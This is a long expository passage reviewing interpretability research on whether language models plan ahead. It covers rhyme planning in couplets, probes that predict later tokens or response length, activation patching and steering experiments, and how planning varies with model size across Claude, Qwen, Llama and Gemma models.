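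Another weakness is the strength of the steering. In the tests of the last word, Lindsey and colleagues pushed features to ten or fifteen times their usual activation, with the sign reversed for suppression. This seems to have disrupted the model's output, producing endings such as "crab, it". The switch from "rabbit" to "habit" is more convincing, because "habit" was already active at the newline and didn't have to be injected.

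A sceptic can also accept every measurement but deny that the model had *chosen* an ending. At the newline it represented two endings, and even after "like a starving" it gave "habit" a probability of 19 percent. Perhaps the model has only a shortlist at the newline and chooses later. Lindsey and colleagues regard weighing several alternatives as a mark of planning, and a shortlist can meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions if each candidate influences the words that lead to it. One would also expect a shortlist from pre-training, which penalizes a model for settling on one word too early. But a shortlist leaves part of the choice to chance. In ordinary sampling, whether the software draws "like" or "a" after "His hunger was" probably has a large effect on whether the line ends with "rabbit" or "habit".

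Finally, the plan in the couplet spans only six words, and convention dictates exactly where the planned word must go. Anthropic's summary makes a broader claim, that Claude plans "many words ahead" and that models "may think on much longer horizons" than one word. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the same mechanism operates in paragraphs or code, and they doubt that a fixed set of features, one for each candidate, could represent a more complex plan.

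## Whether information about later text amounts to a plan

In the couplet experiments, researchers changed a hidden state and observed what the model then wrote. Most of the evidence for longer stretches of text is weaker because it shows that a probe trained on hidden states can predict something the model has not written yet, without testing what happens when those states are changed. Supporters of latent planning conclude that the model has already settled part of its answer, while sceptics reply that text can be predictable without a plan.

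### A few tokens ahead

In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal, Sun and colleagues made an early attempt to find out how far ahead text can be predicted from a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model writes "New" and then "York". They copied the hidden state at "in" into a run on an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", and checked whether that run also produced "New York". The method worked best when they replaced the unrelated prompt with ten vectors trained to bring out the information.

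With the trained vectors, Pal and colleagues predicted the token after next correctly more than 48 percent of the time, against 20.1 percent for a baseline that used only the frequencies of token pairs. But the altered run also received the true next token, so it could use "New" to predict "York". Linear maps that used only the hidden state were right about a quarter of the time. The researchers also tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favors easy text. Accuracy was 95 percent where the model was most confident of its next token and 26 percent where it was least confident.

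Probes do better on predictable text, whatever makes it predictable. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) compared the base version of Llama 2 7B with the version Meta trained further on human preferences. Linear probes were more accurate on the second model when predicting up to three tokens further ahead. The paper's explanation is that this model writes more predictable text, so the probes' higher accuracy is not evidence of more planning.

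*Where's the Plan?* tested whether probes could predict later tokens from a model's hidden states. On continuations of ordinary passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, probes predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than overall token frequencies did, at any layer of three large models. Probes at the line break of a couplet predicted the rhyme word much better, although it came eight tokens later on average. Hidden states therefore seem to contain information about a distant word mainly when the form of the text restricts what that word can be. In most of these models, however, the information at the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme.

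### Properties of a whole response

A model might settle the general shape of a response without settling its words. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tested this by recording the hidden states at the end of a prompt, letting the model write its full response, and training a probe to predict a property of that response from the recorded states. They chose six properties:

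- the number of tokens in the response
- the number of reasoning steps in a math solution
- the animal that appears in a story
- the answer to a multiple-choice question, given after an explanation
- whether the answer to a hard question is correct
- whether the model's verdict on a factual claim matches the truth

The experiments covered four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and their base models. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the rank correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.85 for length and 0.82 for reasoning steps. Training the probe on one dataset and testing it on another lowered these correlations to 0.64 and 0.66. On the other four properties, the probes did better than random guessing.

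Dong and colleagues asked models to explain their answer before giving it, so that a probe could not predict the answer from the opening words. Without the explanation, if a model answered yes-or-no questions in either French or English, a probe could predict "oui" just by detecting that the first word would be French. But a probe could still rely on the prompt. If the prompt sets a story beside a pond, a frog is likely to appear, and a probe could learn this association whether or not the model had chosen a frog.

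A probe can predict something about later text that the model hasn't planned. For example, probes can predict whether a model will answer a medical question correctly, though the model doesn't plan its errors. The hidden states may indicate that the question is hard or the topic unfamiliar, and the error follows from that. Probes could predict answer length in the same way, since hard questions tend to get long answers.

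Dong and colleagues also applied their probes partway through the responses. Accuracy in predicting the animal was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again shortly before the animal appeared. They interpret this pattern as the model outlining its response, then attending to local detail, then refining the outline. A simpler explanation for the late rise is that the text contains more clues by then. They left for future work whether the information the probes detected influences what the model writes.

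Hanna and Ameisen ran such a test on the story task. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. Their probes roughly reproduced the earlier accuracy on Llama-3-8B, the one model that both studies used. They then patched the hidden states from the last token of one prompt, at every layer, into a run on a second prompt that had led to a different animal. The patch contained all the information available to the probe, but the model switched to the first prompt's animal in fewer than 10 percent of cases and usually kept its original one.

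The most likely explanation is that the original story sentence was still available at earlier positions, so the model could work out a suitable animal from it again. The patch replaced only one position, so a plan could still have been spread over several, but the sentences themselves also showed little sign of one. One included "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", and many other animals could be small and curious. Even if the model had chosen the fox early, the words before it did little to prepare for it, so the backward condition would probably fail.

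### The topic of the next paragraph

*ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) looked for information about a whole paragraph at the blank line before it. The paper defines planning at a given scale to mean that information about content at that scale can be decoded before the model writes it. Under this definition, decoding the information is enough to show planning, whereas Hanna and Ameisen also require the information to affect the text.

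The main experiments used Llama 3.2 3B and two decoders. One copied the hidden states at the blank line into a run of the same model with no other text and let it write. The other used a trained linear map to turn the hidden states into a vector that a separate model could expand into text. The researchers compared the results with the paragraph that Llama had really written:

| Information available | Similarity to the real paragraph | Related topic or closer |
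|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 4% |
| Hidden states, copied into an empty context | 0.43 | 43% |
| Hidden states, through the trained map | 0.55 | 76% |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 | 99% |

Revealing the first five tokens of the paragraph gave a similarity of 0.50, so the hidden states were about as informative as those tokens. They conveyed the subject better than the details. The trained map recovered shared details with some supporting facts in only 3 percent of paragraphs, and the copying method did so in 15 percent. When the researchers tried to decode an outline of the whole document from the end of the prompt, they often recovered the general subject but little else.

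The information also appeared late. In Gemma 2 9B, Pochinkov and colleagues decoded the hidden states around the break between two paragraphs on different topics. Averaged over 20 pairs of topics, the similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They describe this as just-in-time planning.

A model that writes without planning would show much the same pattern. At the paragraph break it has to predict the first word of the new paragraph, which depends on the topic, so the topic may be a breadcrumb, encoded only because it helps predict that word. The topic may also come from the prompt. In one of the experiments, the prompt asked for a paragraph about cleaning a house followed by one about either monster trucks or kidney disease, so the model only had to retrieve the second topic from the prompt when it reached the break. Pochinkov and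 colleagues leave open how far the decoded signals affect what the model writes.

### Measuring shared information

A probe can add knowledge of its own, because researchers train it on the very thing it has to predict. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided this by measuring *mutual information*, the amount that one variable reveals about another. For variables A and B it is

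I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero if A and B are independent. With logarithms to base 2, it is the number of bits that knowing A gives about B.

Hidden states contain too many numbers to calculate mutual information directly, so the researchers trained networks to reduce them to a limited set of codes. One network assigned a single code to all the prompt's hidden states from every layer except the last. Another assigned a code to the last-layer hidden state from which the model chose each later token. The researchers counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated the mutual information from those counts. They divided each result by the largest value in the same experiment, so the scores show how information changes with distance but can't be compared in absolute terms between tasks.

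Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small models, with the architecture of the smallest GPT-3, on tasks that require different amounts of foresight. The score fell to about one-fifth of its initial value within ten tokens in text generated from an artificial grammar, where nearby tokens largely determine what can follow. It stayed high for later steps in a path-finding task much like the star graph. On short paths, with two nodes between start and goal, the hidden states over the prompt shared more information with the choice of the second node than with the choice of the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backward from the goal.

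The researchers also tested whether the model represents a correct answer that it does not give. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy path, with no nodes in common. When the model wrote one correct path, its hidden states over the prompt shared 7.6 times as much information with the other correct path as with the decoy. On longer paths, the ratio fell to 1.45 and the share of problems solved fell from 92 to 60 percent. A second model, trained to predict several tokens at once, had ratios of 6.3 on the shorter paths and 1.8 on the longer ones.

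The result on alternative paths is harder to explain by predictability alone, because the model never writes the other path. It suggests that the network identifies which nodes can lead to the goal before it writes any of them. Short paths may exaggerate the effect, because every node on them is directly connected to the start or the goal, so the model could identify these nodes without much search.

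Mutual information doesn't show what the model uses. Suppose a model counts up in twos from a starting number in the prompt, which is equally likely to be any of eight numbers. The prompt then shares three bits of information with every later number, but the model only has to add two to the previous number. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

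### False first steps

If a model did settle its whole response at the start, its early hidden states should predict late tokens well. In the height-listing experiment by Yan and colleagues, predictions instead got worse quickly with distance and improved as the list grew. Yan and colleagues argue that the model does plan whole sequences but keeps changing the plan. In their account, the probability of a response s to a prompt I is

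P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) P(s)

where P(s) represents the model's general habits and P(I | s) is how well the response fits the prompt. A prompt written by a human differs from the model's own text and leaves many responses open, so habit dominates at first. As the model's own output accumulates, fewer continuations fit, and the plan stops shifting.

This account implies that a model should start with a biased answer and then correct itself. To test this, Yan and colleagues gave 64 random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and asked them to continue. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9, and later numbers moved toward the correct mean. When the researchers then gave Llama only its own 64 numbers and asked for more, the first new number averaged 9.4.

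Other conditions were less favorable to the theory. For Llama, the first number differed significantly between the two rounds in five of the seven conditions, but in two of those five it was further from the true mean in the second round. Qwen showed no significant difference in any condition.

The height experiment has weaknesses besides repetition in the lists. Yan and colleagues fitted a separate regression at each position using only 69 lists, although each hidden state contained about 4,000 numbers, so the regressions may partly fit noise. Foresight could look short because the model's plans shift or because it has no long plan. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that free text may behave differently from lists of numbers.

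### Predictable without a plan

In Hanna and Ameisen's example, a model continuing the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6 is predictable without planning, because it doesn't need to represent the hundredth number until it reaches that point. Language can also be predictable without planning when the prompt or the conventions of a genre make later text likely.

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes to predict a response's length from the last hidden state of the prompt. When the prompt told Llama-3.1-8B to count down from a given number, the average error was 5 tokens, compared with 150 for guessing the same length every time. The starting number fixes the length, so the probe only needs to recover that number.

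On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the length is less obvious from the prompt:

| Basis of the prediction | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| The same guess for every problem | 58.7 |
| The length and words of the prompt | 50.5 |
| The model's last hidden state | 42.3 |

Simple features of the prompt's wording thus account for half of the probe's advantage. The rest could reflect a plan or just a better estimate of how much work the problem needs. Some error is unavoidable because random sampling makes the model's answers to the same problem vary in length. Merzouk and colleagues put this variation at 30 to 35 tokens.

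A stronger control uses a different model's hidden states, which can't contain the writer's plan. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) used the hidden states of a small model to predict how many tokens other models would need. On a set of coding problems, its probe explained 75 percent of the variation in length that the models shared and 41 percent of the differences between them. Much of what a probe learns about length is therefore information about the question. The differences between models are a better place to look for planning, but even these may reflect a stable tendency of one model to explain more than another.

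Predictions are also less reliable where the task has no regular structure. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) examined hidden states at the start of written reasoning. The length of the reasoning was predictable mainly in tasks such as parity, where the model works through a sequence item by item and the input's length determines the number of steps.

### The reply from response length

Those who think models plan ahead can reply to the objection that models don't use this information. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before a final answer. A linear probe at the token that opens the reasoning predicted the number of reasoning tokens with a correlation above 0.8.

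The researchers then averaged the hidden states for math problems at each of five levels of difficulty and subtracted the average for the easiest level from each of the others. The four differences pointed in almost the same direction and were larger for harder problems. The models' reasoning became longer when the researchers steered along the average direction, and shorter and generally less accurate when they steered the opposite way, although the latter didn't change the length of the final answer. Merzouk and colleagues also lengthened and shortened Llama's math answers by steering along their probe's direction, but they chose the layer and the range of strengths after trying three layers.

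These experiments show that the models use something related to length, but not that they have chosen a length. Sheng and colleagues built their direction from differences in difficulty and found that it works by changing the score of the token that ends the reasoning. Suppose a model has a 1 in 500 chance of stopping at each token, so that its reasoning averages 500 tokens. If a harder problem lowers the chance to 1 in 1,000, the average doubles even though the model has never chosen a length.

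Even an accurate early estimate may change later. Merzouk and colleagues used a probe to predict the remaining length as Qwen3-4B solved math problems. At the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, the prediction rose by an average of 73 tokens, compared with a fall of about 1 token at comparable positions. The model's internal state may have reflected that more work remained, or the probe may only have learned that "Wait" occurs in long answers.

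### An intervention that would decide it

To show that a model plans a property of the whole response, researchers would have to change the model's representation of that property before the response begins, while leaving the prompt's other information intact. They would also have to keep the first few words fixed, since a different opening can lead to a different ending even without a plan. Then they would check whether the property and the text leading up to it change.

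In the story task, researchers could replace the direction for "fox" with the one for "owl" at the end of the prompt. If the model had planned the animal, an owl should appear, and it should fly in through a window instead of darting into the garage. If only the name changed, this would show forward planning without backward planning. To test whether the model plans length, they could steer it only at the last token of the prompt. If it does, it should fit its material to the new length, for instance by covering fewer points and reaching its conclusion sooner, and not just become more or less likely to stop.

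A negative result would be harder to interpret, as the animal experiment showed, because the model may hold the same information at several positions. The researchers would have to change only the representation of the animal or the length, at every position where it occurs, because copying the hidden states at every position from another prompt would amount to giving the model that prompt. If the response still didn't change, the probe had probably found information that the model does not use as a plan.

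## How planning changes with model size and distance

Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to plan its rhymes, while the models that wrote animal stories showed little sign of a plan. The difference could come from the models or the tasks. To separate the two, Hanna and Ameisen compared five models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In some tasks the planned word was two words ahead, and in others it was at the end of a line of verse. They found planning over the shortest distance, most reliably in the 14-billion-parameter (14B) model, and very little over longer distances.

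### Choosing the article before the noun

The first task extends the prompt about financial records to 458 descriptions of professions and objects. Each description stops just before "a" or "an". About 77 percent of the nouns take "a", so a model could reach that accuracy by always writing "a". Hanna and Ameisen therefore measured recall separately for each article. Recall of "an" is the share of cases requiring "an" in which the model predicts it.

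The second task combines grammar with subtraction. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model should write "is", because the next word will be "1". In the third, which uses Spanish descriptions, the model has to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun such as "pulpo" (octopus).

All the models did well on the more common "a" and "are". They differed on the rarer forms, which a model can get right only by going against its usual habit:

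| Model size | Recall of "an" | Recall of "is" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | none | fails |
| 4B | partial | just below chance |
| 8B | partial, higher than 4B | perfect |
| 14B | above 0.8 | perfect |

In Spanish, recall of "la" rose with model size but never passed 0.6. Hanna and Ameisen found few features for the planned Spanish nouns and suspect that Qwen-3's Spanish is too weak.

The small models failed even though they could work out the answer. When the researchers supplied the correct verb, every model gave the right number of animals. When they supplied the wrong verb, the small models still gave the right number and wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". The 14B model, and a 32B model that the researchers tested only on its output, more often changed the number to suit the verb. After a wrong "is", they tended to write "1" even though the subtraction gave a different number.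 Larger models are therefore better at making the verb and number agree in both directions. They choose the verb to suit the coming number, but they also write a wrong number to match a verb that is already there.

### From "accountant" to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen traced the 14B model's features to find out how it gets the article right, using the prompt "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is". The biologist example shows the model what kind of answer to give, but copying its "a" would produce the wrong article.

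At the final "is", features for accounting and accountants are active. They strengthen features that promote tokens beginning with "acc", and these activate features that promote "an". As in Haiku, the features for the planned word seem to be the ordinary features for that word.

The researchers then searched for such planning features automatically. A feature counted if it was active at the last token of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. They ran two tests on these features:

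- Where a model had answered correctly, they set its planning features to zero. The correct article became less likely, but only when it was "an".
- Where a model had failed, they multiplied the features by five. The probability of "an" rose sharply, while "a" hardly changed.

Multiplying randomly chosen active features by five did not help. The second test also worked on the 4B and 8B models, so they apparently have the later part of the mechanism but often fail to activate the first part. They had far fewer active planning features when they got "an" wrong than when they got it right. The two smallest models had few active planning features whether they were right or wrong, and the 14B model had many.

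The "accountant" features work largely through the features that promote "an". The results above could also arise without this intermediate step, if the "accountant" features promoted "an" directly because the two words often occur together, while a general mechanism promoted articles of either kind. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while freezing all the others at their original values, so that the changes could affect the output only directly. The effect became much weaker, and multiplying the planning features now hurt as often as it helped.

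Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit, with "an" as just its first piece. That explanation is much less plausible for "is 1", where the same kind of intervention also worked.

A smaller test used ten Chinese sentences in which the planned noun determined the measure word before it, much as "loaf" goes with "bread" in English. The researchers suppressed the planning features of one sentence and injected those of another. The model then produced the other sentence's measure word in about 20 to 52 percent of cases, and larger models generally did so more often. Freezing the other features cut the effect by about half, so the planning features' direct effect on the output explains more here than it does for "an". This may be because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

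These agreement tasks are the best evidence for backward planning in open models, but they cover only the shortest distance the definition allows. Working out the planned word is still a breadcrumb here because it helps predict the next token, so the results provide little evidence about plans that help only with later tokens.

### Couplets

To test planning over a longer distance, Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 first lines of couplets on 43 topics and had each model write the second line. After "Two hearts entwined where vows take root", the 0.6B model wrote "And where the stars are born, they sing", and the 14B model wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit". The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60 percent of the time, or about 80 percent if words that share only a vowel sound count as rhymes.

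The larger models mostly used a different mechanism from Haiku's to rhyme. They showed little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Near the end of the line, features that respond to the last few words of a line of verse became active. These made the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve features for its rhyming sound. When the researchers boosted the end-of-line features early in the line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens too soon, sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

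To test for forward planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and injected features from a couplet with a different rhyme. The 14B model then used the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. That is a fairly large effect, because the model rhymed only 60 percent of the time without interference and the automatic search missed many rhyme features.

Backward planning is harder to measure because a line can lead up to its rhyme without containing any one telltale word. Hanna and Ameisen reasoned that if the model had prepared for the new rhyme, the words it wrote under steering should make that rhyme more likely. They removed the last word from the original second line and from the steered one, then had the model finish both while steering it toward the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often from either line, so the steered wording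 had not made that rhyme more likely.

They also had the model finish the lines without steering. It used the original rhyme almost every time when continuing from the original wording, but only about 60 percent of the time when continuing from the steered wording. The researchers had included only couplets that the model had already rhymed correctly, so a score near 100 percent from the original wording was almost guaranteed. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the steered words suited the old rhyme less well.

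Steering did change the words in the middle of the line. In the 8B and 14B models, the steered line diverged from the original sooner than a randomly sampled line did. These couplets might therefore count as planning under the looser test by Nainani and colleagues, which requires earlier words to change but not to suit the later one. Hanna and Ameisen do not count them as planning, though they note that the results for the two largest models lean slightly towards it.

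The result may be mostly negative partly because rhyming is easy. Many English sounds have dozens of rhyming words, and a line written with one sound in mind can often end in another without preparation. A test that required one particular word, such as "rabbit" in the Haiku study, would have a better chance of detecting backward planning.

### Short phrases in stories

In a minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a specific rhyming word that became active a few tokens before it. For example, a "night" feature was active before the model wrote "in the night". These features might be plans for a short phrase, so the researchers used them to steer the models' continuations of fragments of simple children's stories. They checked whether the output contained the word, whether the text made sense up to that point, and whether the words before it had changed to suit it.

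In one story, a girl named Mia originally saw a cat and started to follow it. Boosting the "night" feature changed this to "saw a cat in the night". Boosting the "dream" feature led to phrases such as "recurring dream" and "American dream". "Recurring" is better evidence of preparation than "in the", which can come before almost any noun.

Larger models produced the injected word more often, and their coherent outputs more often adapted the phrase before it. But only about 10 percent of the 14B model's outputs met all three conditions. Steering too strongly made the models produce the word where it didn't fit or repeat only that word. The researchers judged by hand whether the context had adapted, so some of their judgments may have been too generous. The experiment shows that larger models can prepare for an injected word a few tokens ahead, but not how often they prepare for a word this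 way without the injection.

### Why planning might develop piece by piece

Hanna and Ameisen found no general planning mechanism. The circuits for articles and couplets share little except that a feature for the later word or sound influences what follows. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model learns each kind of planning separately, when it reduces the training loss enough to justify the capacity it uses. Articles are much more common than couplets in English text, so a model too small to learn both would learn to plan articles first. Backward planning would come later than forward planning because the model has to learn how to prepare for a word in each kind of context.

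The best support for the idea that training exposure affects planning comes from comparing the finished Qwen-3 models with their base versions, which had only pre-training. The base models were slightly better at "an" from 1.7B upward. The finished models were far better at "is", although the base models could do the subtraction. Choosing articles resembles ordinary text, while number problems are a focus of the later training, so each version planned better on the kind of material it had seen more of. The weak Spanish results fit the same pattern. But the researchers did not test the explanation directly by training models on more or less of a given task. Larger models also have better knowledge and grammar, so the trend with size alone can't show that capacity is what limits planning.

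### Reinforcement learning and the pressure to plan

Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that teacher forcing does little to encourage planning, because a model that fails to predict "an" still receives it from the training text. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own output, so a bad early choice can spoil the rest of the text, and this might encourage planning.

The argument is plausible where an early mistake can't be repaired, as in the star graphs. It is weaker for ordinary prose, because a model that writes "a" too soon can switch to "bookkeeper" and lose nothing. A reward for the whole answer would therefore hardly discourage the mistake.

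Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to write out more of its work. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes small models trained to tell whether a string of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. During next-token training, their accuracy stayed around 50 percent, no better than guessing. As soon as reinforcement learning began, their accuracy rose and their outputs became longer. A model that succeeds by writing more has less need to work things out in advance.

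*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides more direct evidence about training stages by comparing a finished Claude model with its base version. In one message, a user reports taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and no longer feeling pain. While the finished model was still reading the message, its hidden states favored "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". At the same point, the base model's hidden states favored "pain", "now" and "feels". In nine messages that mentioned a bereavement, words of sympathy also appeared earlier and more strongly in the finished model's hidden states, although both models later offered condolences.

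Later training thus seems to make the model do some of its preparation for the reply while it reads the prompt. However, the comparison covers all of that training, so it can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Judging that a dose is dangerous is also different from choosing the words of the reply. The underlying capacity seems to predate this training, since Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the base model already has this kind of internal representation.

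Changing the training objective can have a clearer effect. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) trained models to run their hidden states several steps ahead before producing a visible token. These models did better than ordinarily trained models on structured puzzles such as Sudoku. This shows that models can learn hidden lookahead and benefit from it, but ordinary models do not get this training.

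### Larger models and longer distances

Hanna and Ameisen's feature experiments only cover models up to 14 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 405B is about 29 times larger. The leading companies do not publish the sizes of their current models, but these are far more capable than any Qwen-3 model in the study and probably much larger, so extending the trend to them is a guess. Testing this is difficult partly because few open transcoders exist for large models.

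Limited evidence suggests that larger models plan more. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the line "The soldier marched into the night", it continued "Prepared to face the coming fight", and researchers could already read "fight" from its hidden states at the start of the second line. When they replaced the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the ending changed to "morning light", so the model had changed the word before the rhyme to fit it. The Qwen-3 couplets mostly lacked this backward planning, but this is a single example. The "light" direction might also push the output directly toward "morning", which could be checked with the freezing test that Hanna and Ameisen used on "accountant".

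In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest of these word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, but its sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Writing a sonnet may require these representations for planning, but it also requires them for theme and meaning, and the test doesn't distinguish between these uses.

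As models get larger, the information they represent may also increase before their use of it does. *Where's the Plan?* found that in three model families, larger models held more information at the line break about the coming rhyme, but only one of the largest models relied on it there.

Longer distances remain difficult even for capable models. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* reports that, in written reasoning, a probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens. The probe made useful predictions further ahead only in tasks with a regular pattern.

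A plan can also be hard because it takes many dependent steps, even if it spans few tokens, and increasing model size has helped surprisingly little with such plans. On the star graphs, Xu and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5-7B and a network about one four-thousandth its size, with 1.6 million parameters, both learned to search at most three steps deep. Only the larger model could handle ten arms, so size increased the number of options it could search but not the depth. A change in training increased depth more. After the researchers taught the small network to write out the search and then gradually removed the written steps, it solved six-step graphs with two arms entirely in its hidden states.

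## Why tests of rhyme planning in open models disagree

Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to choose its rhyme words at the newline before the second line, while the Qwen-3 models mostly looked up the rhyme near the end of that line. Four studies have tested how other open models rhyme, and their conclusions range from planning in every model to no sign of planning.

In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues steered 23 models and concluded that latent planning is universal and present even in models with one billion parameters. Nainani and colleagues gave Haiku's carrot couplet to Google's Gemma-2-2B and concluded that it improvised. In *Where's the Plan?*, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui found that the hidden state at the newline controlled the rhyme in only one of 14 models. Jacopin found no such control in four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters.

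The measurements conflict much less than the conclusions do. Different researchers changed hidden states at different positions. Some looked for a rhyming sound and others for one exact word, and not all checked whether the words before the rhyme led up to it.

| Study | Position changed | Target | Test of the words between | Model size | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Newline | Exact word | Yes, mainly in one couplet | Unpublished | Haiku plans |
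| Maar and colleagues | Last word or newline | Rhyme family | Yes | 1B to 32B | Every model plans |
| Nainani and colleagues | Any earlier token | Exact word | Yes, but they only have to change | 2B | Improvisation on the poem, mixed on code |
| Ma and Rui | Last word and newline, separately | Rhyme family | No | 0.6B to 70B | Only Gemma 3 27B uses the newline |
| Jacopin | Newline | Injected word or its rhyme family | No | 0.6B to 2.6B | No plan found at the newline |

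### Changing the last word of the first line

A *rhyme family* is a set of words that rhyme with each other, such as "king", "ring" and "wing". Maar and colleagues chose ten families and had Claude write 105 first lines for each. To steer a model from one family to another, they averaged its hidden states at one position over 85 lines from each family and took the difference:

s = 1.5 × (average for "-ight" lines − average for "-ing" lines)

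They added this vector at one token and one layer, then let the model write the second line. The token was either the last word of the first line or the newline after it, whichever worked better. After a first line that ended in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered toward "-ight".

Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did in ordinary couplets. Only the models that were worst at rhyming, such as the base version of Gemma 3 1B, produced it much less often.

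Ma and Rui got a similar result by patching. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the word to be rhymed, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". Then they copied the hidden state at "fear" into the run on "fright". One model finished its second line with "someone would appear". When they copied the hidden states at all layers at once, the new rhyme appeared in 42 to 90 percent of lines for every model with at least 3 billion parameters. Copying in a hidden state from an unrelated sentence about the weather almost never produced the new rhyme, so the effect depended on the rhyme word and not just on changing the hidden state.

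But neither experiment shows when the model chose its rhyme. A model that chooses only at the last moment can still get the word to rhyme with by attending back to the end of the first line. If the researchers have changed "fright" to "fear" there, the model rhymes with "fear". Editing the prompt itself would have the same effect, and that would not be evidence of a plan. Some of the successful patches came close to editing the prompt. In a pair with "dark" and "night", one of them was at the lowest layer, where a hidden state encodes little more than the current word.

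The circuit that Hanna and Ameisen traced in Qwen-3 is a lookup of this kind. Steering at the last word is therefore good evidence that a model uses the sound stored there, but a model would use that sound whether it planned the rhyme ahead or improvised it.

### Changing the newline

The newline is a better place to look for a plan because it is the same token whatever the first line rhymes with. Changing its hidden state therefore affects only what the model has stored there.

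Many models store the rhyme at the newline. Ma and Rui trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyme word from either the newline or the first token of the second line. In Gemma 3, the newline probes were more accurate by 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters and by 38 at 27 billion. They were also clearly more accurate in the largest Qwen and Llama models. Probes failed to predict words at a similar distance in ordinary passages, so the stored information seems specific to the rhyme.

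Patching showed that most models don't use this information to rhyme. When Ma and Rui replaced the newline's hidden state at every layer, the new rhyme appeared in only 1 percent of lines from Qwen3-32B and 2 percent from Llama 3.1 70B. The exception was Gemma 3 27B, where patching a single layer was enough to change the rhyme. The effect was largest at layer 33, where 63 percent of lines took the new rhyme. With only five pairs of prompts, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 48 to 78 percent, but even 48 percent is far above the result for any other model.

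In the same model, patching the last word worked in the lower layers and largely stopped working around layer 30, where patching the newline began to work. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. By that layer the model has copied the sound to the newline, and later tokens get it from there.

They traced the copying to a few *attention heads*. Each layer has several heads, which compute attention in parallel using separate queries, keys and values. Three heads at the newline gave at least 95 percent of their attention to the last word of the first line. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, but patching the five that attended most strongly to that word produced the new rhyme in 46 percent of lines.

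A stricter test isolated the last word's influence through these heads. The researchers changed only the last word's hidden state, recorded the five heads' outputs at the newline, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise unaltered run. The new rhyme appeared in 57 percent of lines, about 90 percent of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

The results of steering experiments by Maar and colleagues are consistent with this. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2. Size alone doesn't determine whether a model uses the newline, since a 9-billion-parameter model does and a 70-billion-parameter one does not. Both models that use it are Gemma models, but the smaller Gemma 3 models don't, and neither study explains the difference.

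Maar and colleagues also found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". It is active at the newline after the first line of a couplet but not at the newline after the second, when no rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active at newlines, which is consistent with their finding that steering at the newline fails in that model.

Even in Gemma 3 27B, the rhyme can come from either the newline or the last word. When Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to the newline, the model still rhymed well. It also rhymed well when they blocked attention only to the last word, and it failed only when they blocked both. The patching results show that the newline can determine the rhyme, but the model doesn't need it when later tokens can attend to the last word.

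A model could store the rhyme sound at the newline or at the last word of the first line and still look it up only late in the second line. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the rhyme into the second line. These heads attend to the first line's last word and the newline throughout the second line, but they usually influence the output only near its end. In one couplet, the model was about to write "every trick", and steering made it favor "sun and rain". The researchers then removed the steering and inserted only the outputs that these two heads had produced during steering. Across four couplets, this recovered 59 to 93 percent of the effect on the model's choice of words.

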